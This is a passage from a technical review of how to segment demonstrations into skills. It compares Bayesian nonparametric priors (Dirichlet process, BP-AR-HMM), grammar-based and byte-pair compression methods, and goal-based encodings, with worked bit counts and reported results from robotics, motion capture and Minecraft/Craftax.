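Each use of a skill reduces the number of bits needed to encode its next use. The number of bits needed to introduce a new skill rises slowly as segments accumulate, reaching about 10 after 1,000 segments when α = 1. New skills therefore keep appearing, but more and more rarely. Under the prior with α = 1, the expected number of skills is about 3.8 for 24 segments and 7.5 for 1,000. This number grows roughly as α ln n.

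Multiplying the probabilities for all n segments gives the probability of a whole assignment of segments to K skills, which Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, write in this form:

P(assignment) = αᴷ × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)]

The order of the segments doesn't affect their probability, which depends only on how many times each skill is used. With α = 1, XXY and XYX both have probability 1/6.

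The eight demonstrations built from X and Y use each skill 12 times, so with α = 1 this code takes 28.5 bits to encode the assignment. The earlier code needed only 24 because it assumed two equally common skills. The extra 4.5 bits come from leaving the number of skills and their frequencies open. Spelling out X and Y adds 16 bits, as before, for a total of about 45. One skill per demonstration takes 207 bits and one skill per action takes 208, so X and Y still give a much shorter description than either alternative.

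Recorded movements consist of measurements instead of letters, so nobody can spell out a skill at 2 bits per action. The model instead computes a marginal likelihood for all the segments assigned to each skill. The full description length is then

−log P(assignment) − Σₖ log m(segments of skill k)

where m is the marginal likelihood. If two skills describe the same movement, merging them usually shortens the description, because the merged skill's parameters need to be worked out only once. The criterion thus includes a cost for the skills themselves, which LOVE's formula lacks.

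Statisticians often describe the same prior through the Dirichlet process, which assigns frequencies to infinitely many skills. These frequencies are the lengths of pieces broken from a stick of length 1. The first skill gets a random piece of the stick, the second gets a random piece of what remains, and so on. With α = 1, the average lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and a larger α spreads the stick over more skills. Averaging over all ways of breaking the stick gives back the Chinese restaurant process. When each skill also produces observations, the model is a Dirichlet process mixture.

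### A fixed fee for each skill

The price list becomes much simpler in a limiting case that Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, worked out. They assume that each cluster of data points scatters around a mean with variance σ, and let σ shrink towards zero. If α stayed the same, every point that did not lie exactly on an existing mean would end up starting its own cluster. Kulis and Jordan therefore let α shrink too, essentially in proportion to exp(−λ/2σ), where λ is a constant. In the limit, a point joins the nearest cluster unless its squared distance from that cluster's mean exceeds λ, in which case it starts a new one. Repeating this step and updating the means never increases the quantity

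sum of squared distances from the means + λ × number of clusters

The first term is the objective of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm in which the user sets the number of clusters. The second is a fixed penalty for each cluster. Kulis and Jordan note that statisticians had already studied this formula in connection with the Akaike information criterion, an older rule that penalises a model for each parameter.

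Suppose four points lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and each cluster adds a penalty λ to the squared error. The squared error is 101 with one cluster, 1 with two, and 0 with four. The totals are therefore 101 + λ, 1 + 2λ and 4λ, and two clusters give the lowest total for any λ between 0.5 and 100. When groups are this distinct, λ hardly needs tuning. When they overlap, the choice of λ largely determines the number of clusters, so the user is again setting the number of skills, though less directly.

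The formula no longer includes the counts nₖ, so it doesn't favor common skills over rare ones. It resembles a model length without a message length, the reverse of LOVE. The algorithm can also stop at a suboptimal solution, and its result depends on the order in which it processes the points.

In *Small Variance Asymptotics for Non-Parametric Online Robot Learning*, Tanwani and Calinon (2016) applied this limit to demonstrations. Sampling methods for the full Bayesian models are slow, whereas the simplified rule lets a program update its skills after each measurement and then discard it. Their version also learns which cluster tends to follow which and how long each lasts. They used it with a remotely controlled Baxter robot. The program recognises which part of the task the operator is performing and adjusts the robot's movement accordingly.

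### From clusters to sequences

A Chinese restaurant process ignores order, but in a kitchen someone has to open the fridge before taking out the milk. A hidden Markov model captures some of this order. At each time step, the recording is in a hidden state, here a skill, and the current skill determines the probabilities of the next one. An ordinary hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states.

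The hierarchical Dirichlet process removes that limit. It first draws one global list of skills and their frequencies, then draws each skill's successor probabilities as a variation on that list. "Open" and "carry" can therefore both lead to "wipe", with different probabilities. *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2017) explains that if each skill had its own separate Dirichlet process, the processes would have no skills in common, so a robot could never return to an earlier one.

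Kulis and Jordan also took the small-variance limit of a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which clusters several data sets together. The resulting objective has two penalties, one for each cluster within a data set and one for each cluster in the shared list. If each data set is a demonstration and each shared cluster is a skill, using an existing skill in another demonstration adds only the first penalty, while adding a new skill incurs both.

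In this form, the prior does not distinguish between staying with a skill and moving to another, and Wu and colleagues report that it favours unrealistically fast switching. Adding a "sticky" term, κ, corrects this by raising the probability of staying. Suppose a recording can use five skills and each has a prior weight of 1. Without κ, the expected probability of staying is 1/5, and a skill lasts 1.25 time steps on average. With κ = 45, the probability is (1 + 45)/(5 + 45) = 0.92, and a skill lasts 12.5 steps. Encoding a stay then takes 0.12 bits, and encoding a switch to a particular other skill takes 5.6 bits. The sticky term thus sets the penalty for a boundary, much as λ sets the penalty for a skill. It also nearly eliminates the bits that a code wastes by naming the skill again at every step.

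The hierarchical Dirichlet process has another drawback when it handles many demonstrations, because they all draw on the same list with the same successor probabilities. In *Joint Modeling of Multiple Time Series via the Beta Process*, Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014) describe a model in which each recording has its own subset of the shared skills. They call it the beta process autoregressive hidden Markov model, or BP-AR-HMM. It has three parts:

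1. A beta process gives each of infinitely many skills a probability of appearing in a recording, and a coin flip for each skill decides whether it does.
2. Within a recording, a sticky hidden Markov model switches only between the chosen skills.
3. Each skill predicts the next posture from the preceding ones with a linear formula plus random noise.

The first part uses the Indian buffet process, in which customers stand for recordings and dishes for skills. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer i then takes each earlier dish with probability mₖ/i, where mₖ is the number of previous customers who took it, and also tries α/i new dishes on average. For the fourth recording, a skill that appeared in two of the first three has a probability of 2/4, so its inclusion takes 1 bit to encode. With α = 4, the fourth recording adds one new skill on average.

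The linear formula for time step t is

yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aᵣyₜ₋ᵣ + noise

where yₜ lists the measurements at that moment and each skill has its own matrices A₁ to Aᵣ. Even with only one previous time step, a skill that covers 12 measurements needs 222 numbers, 144 for the matrix and 78 for the noise. Averaging over all of them makes a rarely used skill expensive.

### Where the human labels scored worse

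Fox and colleagues tested the model on six recordings from a Carnegie Mellon University motion-capture database, three each of two people doing exercises such as squats, jogging, arm circles and twists. The data consisted of 12 measurements, mostly joint angles, taken every tenth of a second. Human annotators had labelled each moment with one of 12 exercises. The performers presumably knew which exercise they were doing, so these labels are probably closer to the intended structure than most annotations are.

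The researchers searched the possible decompositions with Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which starts from one decomposition, proposes random changes, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favours more probable results. Their new sampler could add a skill, delete one, split one in two or merge two into one. The standard acceptance rule made merges difficult because it includes the probability that a later split would restore the original skills exactly, which is small when a split can turn out in a vast number of ways. The researchers therefore weakened this part of the rule early in some runs.

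They ran 25 chains of each sampler for ten hours. With the new moves and the weakened rule, most chains reached good decompositions within two hours. An older sampler, which proposed new skills without looking at the data, found nothing close to them in ten hours. Its best run gave several labels to a single exercise, and that decomposition had a lower joint probability, the probability of the data together with the assignment of skills. The criterion therefore ranked the better decomposition higher, but the older sampler's search didn't reach it.

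Even the best decompositions mislabelled nearly 20% of time steps, after the researchers matched learned skills to human labels as favourably as possible. Ordinary hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures did worse with every number of states the researchers tried. Both alternatives allow any exercise to appear in any recording, and they were worse than the BP-AR-HMM at recovering which exercises each recording contained.

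The remaining 20% error could mean that the human labels have the highest joint probability and the sampler failed to find them, or that some other decomposition has a higher one. To find out which, Fox and colleagues started the sampler from the human labels. The chains deleted some of the exercises that occurred in only one recording, and consistently replaced "side-bend" with "twist". Adding the missing exercises back lowered the joint probability.

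Poor search cannot explain this result, because the sampler started from the human labels and the decomposition that mislabels the side-bends has a higher joint probability. A higher joint probability means a shorter code, so the human decomposition takes more bits, and even a perfect search would not return it. The chains that started from the human labels ended at about the same joint probability as the best chain that started from a single skill, which suggests that the sampler was searching reasonably well.

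The side-bend probably disappeared as a separate skill because it was too rare to justify the penalty for extra parameters, even though the demonstrator performed it as a different exercise from the twist. It appears in only one recording, so those parameters would improve the fit on only a small amount of data. A twist skill already exists, and both exercises presumably involve mainly the waist. Describing the side-bends as slightly odd twists fits them less well but requires one fewer skill.

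Fox and colleagues blame the movement model and conclude that future work should improve it to capture the exercises that only one person performs. In their model, a skill is a single linear rule that stays the same over time and across people. They also found the opposite error, where one stretch of jogging received a separate label because only part of the body moved as it did in the other recordings. A richer model might group the two kinds of jogging together and still separate side-bends from twists.

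This reply is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not repeat the check with a better movement model. It also makes the criterion harder to rely on. The movement model is part of the code, so the reply amounts to saying that the right code would give the right exercises, and without human labels nobody would have noticed that this code was wrong. Fox and colleagues also applied the model to 124 recordings, where it found 33 behaviours after a day of computation. They named 16 of these after looking at the results, and describe the segments as coherent. Because the full set had no annotations, they could not say how many real exercises the model had mishandled as it did the side-bend.

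### Skills for robots and surgeons

Robotics researchers adopted the BP-AR-HMM because it finds repeated movements without being given a list of skills. In *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations*, Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues used an early version to divide demonstrations for a PR2, a two-armed mobile robot. They turned the segments into dynamic movement primitives, which are templates that a robot can replay towards a new target, and the robot learned a task with several steps. Wu and colleagues call the skill recognition in this work reliable and consistent, but point out that it modelled only the robot's pose, in a task with little physical contact. For their own snap-together assembly task, they applied a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process to force measurements.

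A segment can be useful to a robot even if nobody knows what the demonstrator meant by it. In *Complex Task Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations*, Niekum first uses the nonparametric model to divide the demonstrations into skills, then separately infers the user's intentions for each skill so that the robot can improve it by reinforcement learning.

Other work does not make this distinction. For *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) recorded drivers in a simulator, with markers on both hands and the steering wheel. They wanted to model the driver's intentions, such as turning left or answering the phone, so that a car could give suitable warnings. A beta process model found recurring patterns of movement in four recordings, and they treated these patterns as the driver's possible states. Reaching for the phone and reaching for the dashboard could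 produce similar hand-marker data, and the list of states would then be missing an intention that matters for safety.

Surgery poses a different problem, because surgeons make many small movements that are not part of the procedure. Berkeley Automation's *Transition State Clustering* presents a method by Krishnan and colleagues that marks each moment in a recording of robotic surgery when the motion changes from one linear pattern to another. It groups the changes that happen at similar places and times in different demonstrations, and a hierarchical Dirichlet process mixture determines the number of groups. As *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) explains, the method assumes that the order of actions is partly the same in every demonstration, and discards boundaries that come from inconsistent movement. A boundary that most surgeons share is more likely to belong to the procedure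 than to one person's habits. However, the same filter would remove a step that a single surgeon added on purpose, as the beta process did with the side-bend. Researchers later added video features, a vote to remove spurious boundaries and a step that merges similar neighbouring segments, so the nonparametric prior alone evidently did not prevent unnecessary boundaries.

More recent systems combine these priors with neural networks. *Robotic Long-Horizon Manipulation with Bayesian Non-parametric Skill Priors* (2025) describes an encoder that maps stretches of action to points in an abstract space, and a Dirichlet process mixture that groups those points. Training starts with one group and creates or merges groups whenever this raises the evidence lower bound. No cap on labels is needed. However, the encoder changes during training, so the number of groups also depends on how the network arranges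 the points. Other researchers have changed what the groups represent. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) compares actions by the subgoal they lead to, and Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, use a beta process model in which rewards replace linear movements.

### Does the number of skills settle down?

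A Dirichlet process mixture can fail to find the true number of skills, however many demonstrations it has. Miller and Harrison (2013) proved this in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*. They distinguish components, the sources that generate the data, from clusters, the groups that the model forms. If the data come from a finite number t of components and the concentration parameter stays fixed, the probability that the model assigns to exactly t clusters does not approach 1 as the data grow. The result covers many kinds of component, including Gaussians, and also applies to Pitman–Yor processes, which generalise the Dirichlet process.

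In a simulation with four Gaussian components, the model typically formed four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones. The prior explains the extra clusters. With α = 1 and 100 segments, the prior probability that all segments belong to one cluster is 1/100. The probability of splitting off one particular segment is 1/9,900, which adds 6.6 bits to the description. But any of the 100 segments could be split off, so the total probability of one large cluster and one stray segment is 1/99, slightly more than that of a single cluster. If the split doesn't worsen the fit much, the data can't rule it out, and the same holds for a million segments.

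This result is less damaging for choosing a decomposition than it first appears, because it concerns the total probability of a given number of clusters, summed over a huge number of assignments. A method that reports only the shortest description compares assignments one at a time, so a stray segment still gets its own cluster only if that saves more than the 6.6 bits it adds. The theorem also does not directly cover the BP-AR-HMM, which has a different prior and estimates its concentration parameters from the data. Miller and Harrison see the problem as a misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures, which are very good at estimating the overall distribution of data. These models assume infinitely many components, so they can be expected to keep finding more.

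Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that with a fixed and large enough α, the number of clusters grows in proportion to log n. But the share of the data outside the clusters that match the true components shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 segments. A skill library could therefore leave out the tiny extra clusters without losing much, but counting all the clusters would give the wrong number of skills.

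There are also ways to get the number right:

- One can put a prior directly on the number of components, which Miller and Harrison recommend to anyone who wants to estimate that number.
- One can treat α as unknown. Ascolani and colleagues proved that the number of clusters can then converge to the truth, because the estimate of α falls towards zero and new clusters become ever more expensive. Their general proof requires components that do not overlap at all.
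- One can merge and remove clusters afterwards. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, extended a procedure of this kind to several other priors, after showing that those priors have the same problem.

The first two are now common practice. *CliPS* (2026) recommends using a Dirichlet process to find the number of clusters only if α has its own prior. It also lists two alternatives, a prior on the number of components and a finite mixture that starts with too many components.

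Apart from a few special cases, these guarantees all assume that the model describes each component correctly. For skills, this means the movement model must be correct, and a linear rule for jogging doesn't meet that condition. Miller and Harrison warned that estimates of the number of components are likely to be very sensitive to errors in the component model. Alamichel and colleagues cite a later proof that, even with a prior on the number of components, the estimate grows without limit if the assumed family of components is wrong.

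The number of skills a model finds depends partly on how much data it has. If two linear rules describe jogging better than one, the second rule shortens the description of every second of jogging a little, so the total reduction grows in proportion to the length of the recordings. The penalty for an extra skill grows only logarithmically. With enough jogging, the reduction always exceeds the penalty for a second rule, and then for a third, although the runner is still just jogging. In a small dataset, the same criterion can merge two exercises that the demonstrator kept apart, as it did with the side-bends.

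One proposed remedy, which Alamichel and colleagues also mention, is a "coarsened" posterior. It requires only that the model produce data close to the recordings, so small misfits no longer justify new components. One study used it to estimate the number of components with Gaussians even though the true components were skewed. To apply it to demonstrations, someone would have to decide how different two ways of jogging must be before they count as two skills.

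## What do grammar and token-merging methods find in action sequences?

Grammar and token-merging methods look for exact repeats in a string of symbols. An earlier step therefore has to turn each recording into such a string and decide which variations, such as two ways of jogging, count as the same movement. The methods are fast and produce a hierarchy in which a skill can contain smaller skills.

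### Two ways to shorten the same string

Nevill-Manning and Witten work through the string abcdbcabcd in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*. The string could represent a recording of someone in a kitchen, where a is opening the cupboard, b is picking something up, c is putting it on the counter and d is closing the cupboard. The person fetches one thing from the cupboard, moves another that was already out, and then fetches a third.

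Their algorithm, Sequitur, reads the string one symbol at a time and builds a grammar, which is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several. It enforces two constraints:

1. No pair of neighbouring symbols may occur twice in the grammar.
2. The grammar must use every rule at least twice.

The rule S stands for the whole recording and is exempt from the second constraint.

| Read so far | Grammar | Reason for the change |
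|---|---|---|
| abcd | S → abcd | No pair repeats yet |
| abcdbc | S → aAdA, A → bc | bc occurs twice, so A replaces it |
| abcdbcabc | S → BdAB, A → bc, B → aA | A replaces the third bc; now aA occurs twice, so B replaces it |
| abcdbcabcd | S → CAC, A → bc, C → aAd | Bd occurs twice, so C replaces it; only C still uses B, so B dissolves into C |

In kitchen terms, A is "move something" and C is "open the cupboard, move something, close the cupboard". The recording becomes fetch, move, fetch.

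Byte-pair encoding began as a file-compression technique, and most language models now use it to divide text into tokens. It counts each pair of adjacent symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the user has chosen. In the kitchen string, bc occurs three times and becomes P, which gives aPdPaPd. aP and Pd then tie at two occurrences each. Merging aP into Q gives QdPQd, and then merging Qd into R gives RPR.

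Both algorithms produce fetch, move, fetch at the top level, but the trees below differ. Sequitur's C has three parts side by side. Byte-pair encoding joins only two symbols at a time, so R consists of Q and d, and the vocabulary keeps Q, "open the cupboard and move something", as a separate unit. If the tie had gone the other way, the leftover unit would have been "move something and close the cupboard". If the vocabulary had been limited to six symbols instead of seven, the merging would have stopped at QdPQd, and closing the cupboard would have been a separate step.

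Neither algorithm minimises a description length, but Sequitur comes closer because it limits the number of symbols in the whole grammar, including the rules. Creating a rule for a pair that occurs twice saves nothing, but reusing an existing rule or dissolving a rule that is used only once saves one symbol. For the kitchen string, Sequitur reduces the total from ten symbols to eight. Byte-pair encoding greedily shortens only the message, which ends up with three symbols, but the three dictionary entries add six more, for a total of nine. The algorithm doesn't count those entries, and the cap on the vocabulary substitutes for a model length, much as the ten labels did in LOVE.

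A grammar can also have fewer symbols than the original string but take more bits. At 2 bits per action, the string takes 20 bits. Sequitur's grammar has eight symbols drawn from a set of six, so each takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and the grammar takes about 20.7 bits, even before the code marks where each rule ends. Measured in bits, the string is too short to justify any rules, but Sequitur creates them at the first repeat.

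Sequitur's reading order can also make its grammar longer than necessary. The shortest grammar for aabaaab is S → AaA with A → aab, which has six symbols. Sequitur reads the second aa before it reads the second aab, so it ends with S → AbAab and A → aa, which has seven symbols, as many as the string itself. Both grammars satisfy the two constraints, and Nevill-Manning and Witten accept either.

Sequitur needs only two occurrences to form a rule, so the number of rules keeps growing as the input gets longer. In a novel of 760,000 characters, it grew roughly in proportion to the text, because Sequitur went on to build phrases after it had found the words. A long recording of activity in a kitchen would presumably keep producing new rules in the same way.

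### Minecraft and Craftax as strings of skills

Harvey and colleagues built Hierarchical Skill Discovery (HiSD) around Sequitur, but it places boundaries using optimal transport, not compression. Optimal transport matches two sets so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Here the sets are the frames of a recording and up to K skills, with K chosen by the user. The penalty for a match is lower the better the frame fits the skill, and HiSD adds penalties for labels that switch too often between frames and for implausible overall proportions of skills.

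HiSD then collapses each run of identical labels into one symbol, so a long walk and a short walk look the same. It joins all the recordings into one string, with a separator that no rule may include, and runs Sequitur on it. Compression therefore affects only the trees, since the segmentation scores come from the optimal transport step.

The researchers compared HiSD with CompILE, the segment-by-segment model described earlier, and with OMPN (Ordered Memory Policy Network), which learns a hierarchy of fixed depth. They used 500 recordings per task. The first three columns of numbers give the overlap with the program-made labels, which is the time shared by a found segment and a labelled one, divided by the time covered by either. The last two columns give the number of different trees that Sequitur produced.

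| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE | Trees from clean labels | Trees from HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone in any order | 63% | 75% | 76% | 9 | 9 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% | 1 | 36 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varied order | 59% | 27% | 32% | 7 | 47 |
| Craftax, six mixed goals | 62% | 49% | 56% | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft, 44 labels | 31% | 14% | 6% | 293 | 500 |
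| Minecraft, 14 labels | 38% | 14% | 6% | 151 | 500 |

On the easiest task, with only two skills, both rivals beat HiSD. Harvey and colleagues gave both rivals the recorded actions and the correct order of subtasks, and also gave CompILE the number of segments, whereas HiSD had only image features and K. HiSD's lead on the harder tasks is therefore notable, though its confidence interval overlaps with CompILE's for the mixed goals and the fixed-order pickaxe. The tuning, however, favoured HiSD, because the researchers searched its settings automatically for every task but set the rivals' settings for Minecraft by hand.

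Overlap can depend heavily on K. In a separate test on the fixed-order pickaxe, it was 78% with K at the true value of five, 47% with six and 76% with seven. The result for six doesn't fit Harvey and colleagues' description of the method as fairly robust to setting K too high.

In the fixed-order task, the clean labels form the same sequence of seven segments in all 500 recordings, starting with wood and ending with the stone pickaxe. No pair of neighbouring segments repeats within the sequence, so any shorter rule would be used only once. Sequitur therefore puts all seven steps into a single flat rule. This is the useless decomposition with one skill per demonstration, and here it serves as the reference.

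HiSD found 36 trees where the labels gave one. The order of the steps never changed, so the extra trees presumably come from segmentation errors. Harvey and colleagues call one of these trees more informative than the flat reference because it groups the steps, but if segmentation errors broke up the long repeat, they also created those groups.

With clean labels, the grammar finds nested groups once the order of steps varies. The recipes are the same in both versions of the task, so a player who plans from them has the same subgoals whether or not the order varies. For example, a stone pickaxe always takes wood and stone, and mining stone always takes a wooden pickaxe. The grammar's groups, however, depend on which steps stay together when the order changes.

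All the reference trees come from running the same modified Sequitur on the clean labels. Comparing the tree counts (36 with 1, or 500 with 151) therefore measures how much segmentation errors disturb Sequitur. Even a perfect score would not show that the trees match a plan. The trees can also differ when the counts are equal. In the wood-and-stone task both sets contain nine trees, but HiSD's trees average 4.7 nodes and the reference trees average 6.0.

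In Minecraft, Sequitur produces 151 different trees for 500 recordings of one task, even when the labels are clean. It needs exact repeats, so a detour to dig up dirt changes the string and often the tree. With HiSD's noisier labels, every recording gets its own tree, and the trees average 84 nodes instead of 21.

An agent with HiSD's skills and groups learned to make a wooden pickaxe in about 30,000 steps, faster than an agent with the same skills but no groups. The two agents differ only in the hierarchy, so the gain comes from the grammar. However, faster learning doesn't show that the boundaries are well placed, because DDO also sped up learning with badly placed ones.

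### Macros from a puzzle and from command logs

Lange and Faisal (2019), in *Semantic RL with Action Grammars*, treat the actions that solve a task as a sentence, infer its grammar rules, and turn each rule into a macro, a fixed sequence of actions that an agent can choose as a single step. Their k-Sequitur algorithm requires a pair to occur k times before it creates a rule, so it ignores more chance repeats. Their other algorithm, G-Lexis, has the explicit objective of minimizing the grammar's total size, and repeatedly adds the substring that reduces it most. It searches greedily because finding the true minimum is computationally intractable.

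Lange and Faisal tested both on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one pole to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for five disks has 31 moves. The puzzle has six kinds of move, which they label a to f. From one such solution, Sequitur with k = 2 extracted four macros: baf, bc, ec and bafbcd.

The macro baf moves the two smallest disks to the spare pole, which is a sensible subgoal. In bafbcd, the next b moves a larger disk to the target pole, and c and d begin to put the two small disks back on top of it, which would take one more b to finish. The full solution contains bafbcd three times, each time followed by b, but the macro doesn't include that b. In the first two cases, the b is instead the first move of the next macro.

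Hanoi is a good test because its sensible plan is well known: move the upper four disks aside, move the largest disk, and move the four back. The largest disk moves only once, on the sixteenth move. That move falls in the middle of the second bafbcd, so the macro crosses the most important boundary in the plan. This is partly because b means "from the first pole to the target" whichever disk is on top. If the code also specified the disk, these moves would have different symbols.

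Lange and Faisal measured learning speed, which the macros improved considerably. Macros from a four-disk solution also helped with six disks. When an agent inferred macros from its own behaviour as it learned, these came to resemble the macros inferred from an optimal solution. As with HiSD, the standard for comparison was itself the output of grammar inference. Lange and Faisal did not compare the macros with subgoals that people reported.

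Human behaviour is the subject of Odem (2025), in *Toward Strategy Identification and Subtask Decomposition In Task Exploration*. The data are the Linux commands that participants typed in two hacking competitions, with twelve tasks and between 10 and 100 people per task. The method looks for sequences of two, three or four commands that occur together more often than chance. For a pair, the measure is pointwise mutual information:

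PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the code length saved by encoding commands together instead of separately. If two commands each make up a tenth of the log, encoding them separately takes 6.6 bits. If the pair has a probability of one in twenty, encoding it as a unit takes 4.3 bits, so the PMI is 2.3 bits. Odem keeps every sequence with a PMI above zero. This criterion has no counterpart to the model length in MDL, and a pair of rare commands can score very high after appearing together only once. Odem also requires a subtask to be transferable between different people's runs, which helps exclude some of these coincidences.

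Much of what the method finds depends on how the logs are prepared. Odem reduces each command to its first word, merges synonyms and removes file editing, on the grounds that writing a script does not advance the task until someone runs it. But for a participant who spent half an hour writing an exploit, writing it was arguably the main subtask. The pipeline uses only the logs, so participants' stated goals play no part in defining the subtasks.

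### Tokens for controlling robots

Robotics researchers now use byte-pair encoding to prepare data for learning. In *PRISE*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) first train a network to assign one of ten codes to each action, taking the robot's current situation into account. They then use byte-pair encoding to merge common sequences of codes until there are 200 tokens. To act, the robot chooses a token, and a decoder turns the token's codes into movements one by one.

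Merging improved success rates in two simulations. After five demonstrations of each new task, robots in LIBERO succeeded 52.7% of the time with merged tokens and 43.5% with single codes. In MetaWorld, the rates were 66.8% and 60.1%, respectively.

More compression was not always better, however. Zheng and colleagues warn that a large vocabulary includes long, rare sequences that shorten the training data but may never occur in a new task. Performance in LIBERO fell when the vocabulary was very large or very small. The length of the tokens, or "skills", also depends on how coarsely the researchers describe single actions. Tokens were shorter with 40 codes than with ten, because sequences repeat exactly less often when the codes are finer.

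Zheng and colleagues report success rates but don't compare their tokens with human subtasks, though they could have. For example, one LIBERO instruction is to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, so one could check whether a token ends when the stove is on. Their training procedure doesn't need a single division of the demonstration, because it labels every time step with the longest token that could start there, and those tokens overlap.

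The tokens in *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) are even further from subtasks. FAST cuts a robot's movements into one-second chunks. It then uses a discrete cosine transform, the technique behind JPEG images, to express each joint's movement in a chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. It rounds the strengths of these waves, which turns most of them into zeros, and uses byte-pair encoding to merge common combinations of the remaining values. Each token therefore describes part of the movement's shape over the whole second, and the only boundaries in time are the fixed cuts between chunks.

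This compression helps policies learn. A two-armed robot folding T-shirts produces 700 values per second, which FAST reduces to 53 tokens. Before compression, each value is nearly the same as the one before, so a network trained to predict the next value can do well by copying the last. Policies trained on FAST tokens learned to fold shirts and clear a table, while policies trained on the uncompressed values made no progress on either task. Without the byte-pair step, performance dropped but was still better than with no compression.

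Pertsch and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently effective compression of the actions should speed up training. If so, a robot's success is little evidence for the particular units a compressor found, because a different compressor with different units would have helped too. Later work keeps the same priorities. *FASTer* (2025) evaluates a learned tokeniser by how accurately it reconstructs movements for a given code length and how well robots perform with it. *ActionPiece* (2026), which reviews several successors to FAST, adds a training signal to preserve the physical order of actions. These goals are sensible for control, but none requires a token to correspond to something a person would call a subtask.

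### Rare steps that must survive

*SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compresses a different kind of skill, files of written instructions that a language-model agent reads before a task. Such agents often add a warning or an example to the file after each failure. In the paper's tests, five rounds of these additions made the files about five times as long on average, partly because the same rule appeared in several places.

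SkillZip divides the file into requirements, such as steps, conditions, tool arguments and output fields, and looks for the shortest text that still contains all of them:

minimise L(K) + L(R | K), subject to every extracted requirement remaining in K or R

K is the set of shared rules and procedures, and R is everything else, including exceptions. Together they form a two-part code with a constraint. As with X and Y, a repeated procedure gets its own definition only if that shortens the total. In one example, replacing copies that took 94 tokens with a definition (32 tokens), references to it (17) and exceptions (3) saves 42 tokens.

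The constraint addresses a weakness of judging importance by frequency. Sequitur is lossless, so it keeps rare actions, but it doesn't create rules for them. A lossy method can remove whatever seldom matters in its data, much as the motion-capture model dropped the side-bend. For an agent, the rare item may be a condition under which it must not overwrite a file. SkillZip keeps such a condition however rarely it applies. Testing the shortened file on sample tasks isn't enough to protect the condition, because the samples may never trigger it.

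Across three language models and three benchmarks, SkillZip shortened the files by 31% on average, and the mean score was 0.577, compared with 0.570 for the full files. These averages are reassuring about ordinary tasks but are weak evidence about rare conditions, which affect few tasks. The guarantee also covers only the requirements that a language model recognised when it parsed the file. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have SkillZip copy uncertain passages word for word.

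In a written skill, words such as "must" and "never" mark a requirement even if it appears only once, but a kitchen recording has no such markers. Someone might open the cupboard ten times and turn off the gas once. A method that protected necessary steps would need information from another source to identify turning off the gas as necessary.

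## Does it help to encode goals instead of movements?

Two walks to the fridge that start from different places contain no repeated sequence of movements for a grammar to compress. Some models therefore encode where the demonstrator is going. The sender transmits a subgoal, and the receiver works out the best ways to reach it. The sender then needs more bits only to specify which of several equally good actions the demonstrator took and to record any departures from the best actions. The actions therefore take few bits to encode if the demonstrator pursues the subgoal competently.

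The usual formula for the probability of an action is a softmax:

P(a | s, g) = exp(α Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s when trying to reach subgoal g. It is the total expected reward from taking a and then the best actions afterward, with later rewards counting for less. The sum runs over all available actions a′. α measures confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 every action is equally probable, and as α grows, the probability concentrates on the best ones.

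### Two routes to the milk

Suppose the milk is in one cell of an 8 × 8 grid. In one demonstration, a person starts three cells to the left of the milk and two below it, and moves right, right, right, up, up. In another, the person starts three cells to the right and two above, and moves left, left, left, down, down. The two sequences share no actions, and encoding both at 2 bits per action takes 20 bits.

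For simplicity, suppose a step has a value of 1 if it shortens the way to the subgoal and 0 otherwise. With α = ln 30, a good step (value 1) is 30 times as probable as a bad one. While the person and the milk are in different rows and columns, two of the four actions are good, and encoding the chosen one takes 1.05 bits. Once they share a row or column, only one action is good, and encoding it takes 0.14 bits. Each path therefore takes about 3.4 bits. The sender also transmits the milk's position once, which takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the total for both paths is 12.8 bits. Both paths are now the same type of segment, "go to the milk", and a third visit from anywhere on the grid needs no new skill.

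These figures leave out the skill names, the boundaries, and the grid map and route-finding method that sender and receiver must share. The map and method are the same for every decomposition, so they don't affect the comparison directly. But they determine which behaviour can be encoded briefly, and an error in them can change where the boundaries are placed.

### A subgoal for every step

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded states and actions to infer which reward a demonstrator was pursuing. Early methods looked for one reward function that explained all the recorded behavior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) allowed several, but still assigned only one to each demonstration. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) proposed dividing the individual steps among many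 simple rewards, each positive in a single state, called the subgoal, and zero everywhere else.

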